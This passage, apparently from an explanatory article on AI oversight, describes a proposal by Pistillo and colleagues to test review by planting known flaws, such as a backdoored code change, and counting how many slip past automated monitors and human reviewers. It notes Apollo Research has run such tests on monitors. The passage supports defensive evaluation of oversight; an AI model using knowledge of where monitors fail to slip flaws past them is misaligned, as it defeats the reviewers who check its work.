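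They can also measure whether the review works. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security services already test their staff this way, by showing images of fictitious weapons on X-ray screens. Anthropic and OpenAI have let Apollo Research run similar tests on their automated monitors, but no AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.
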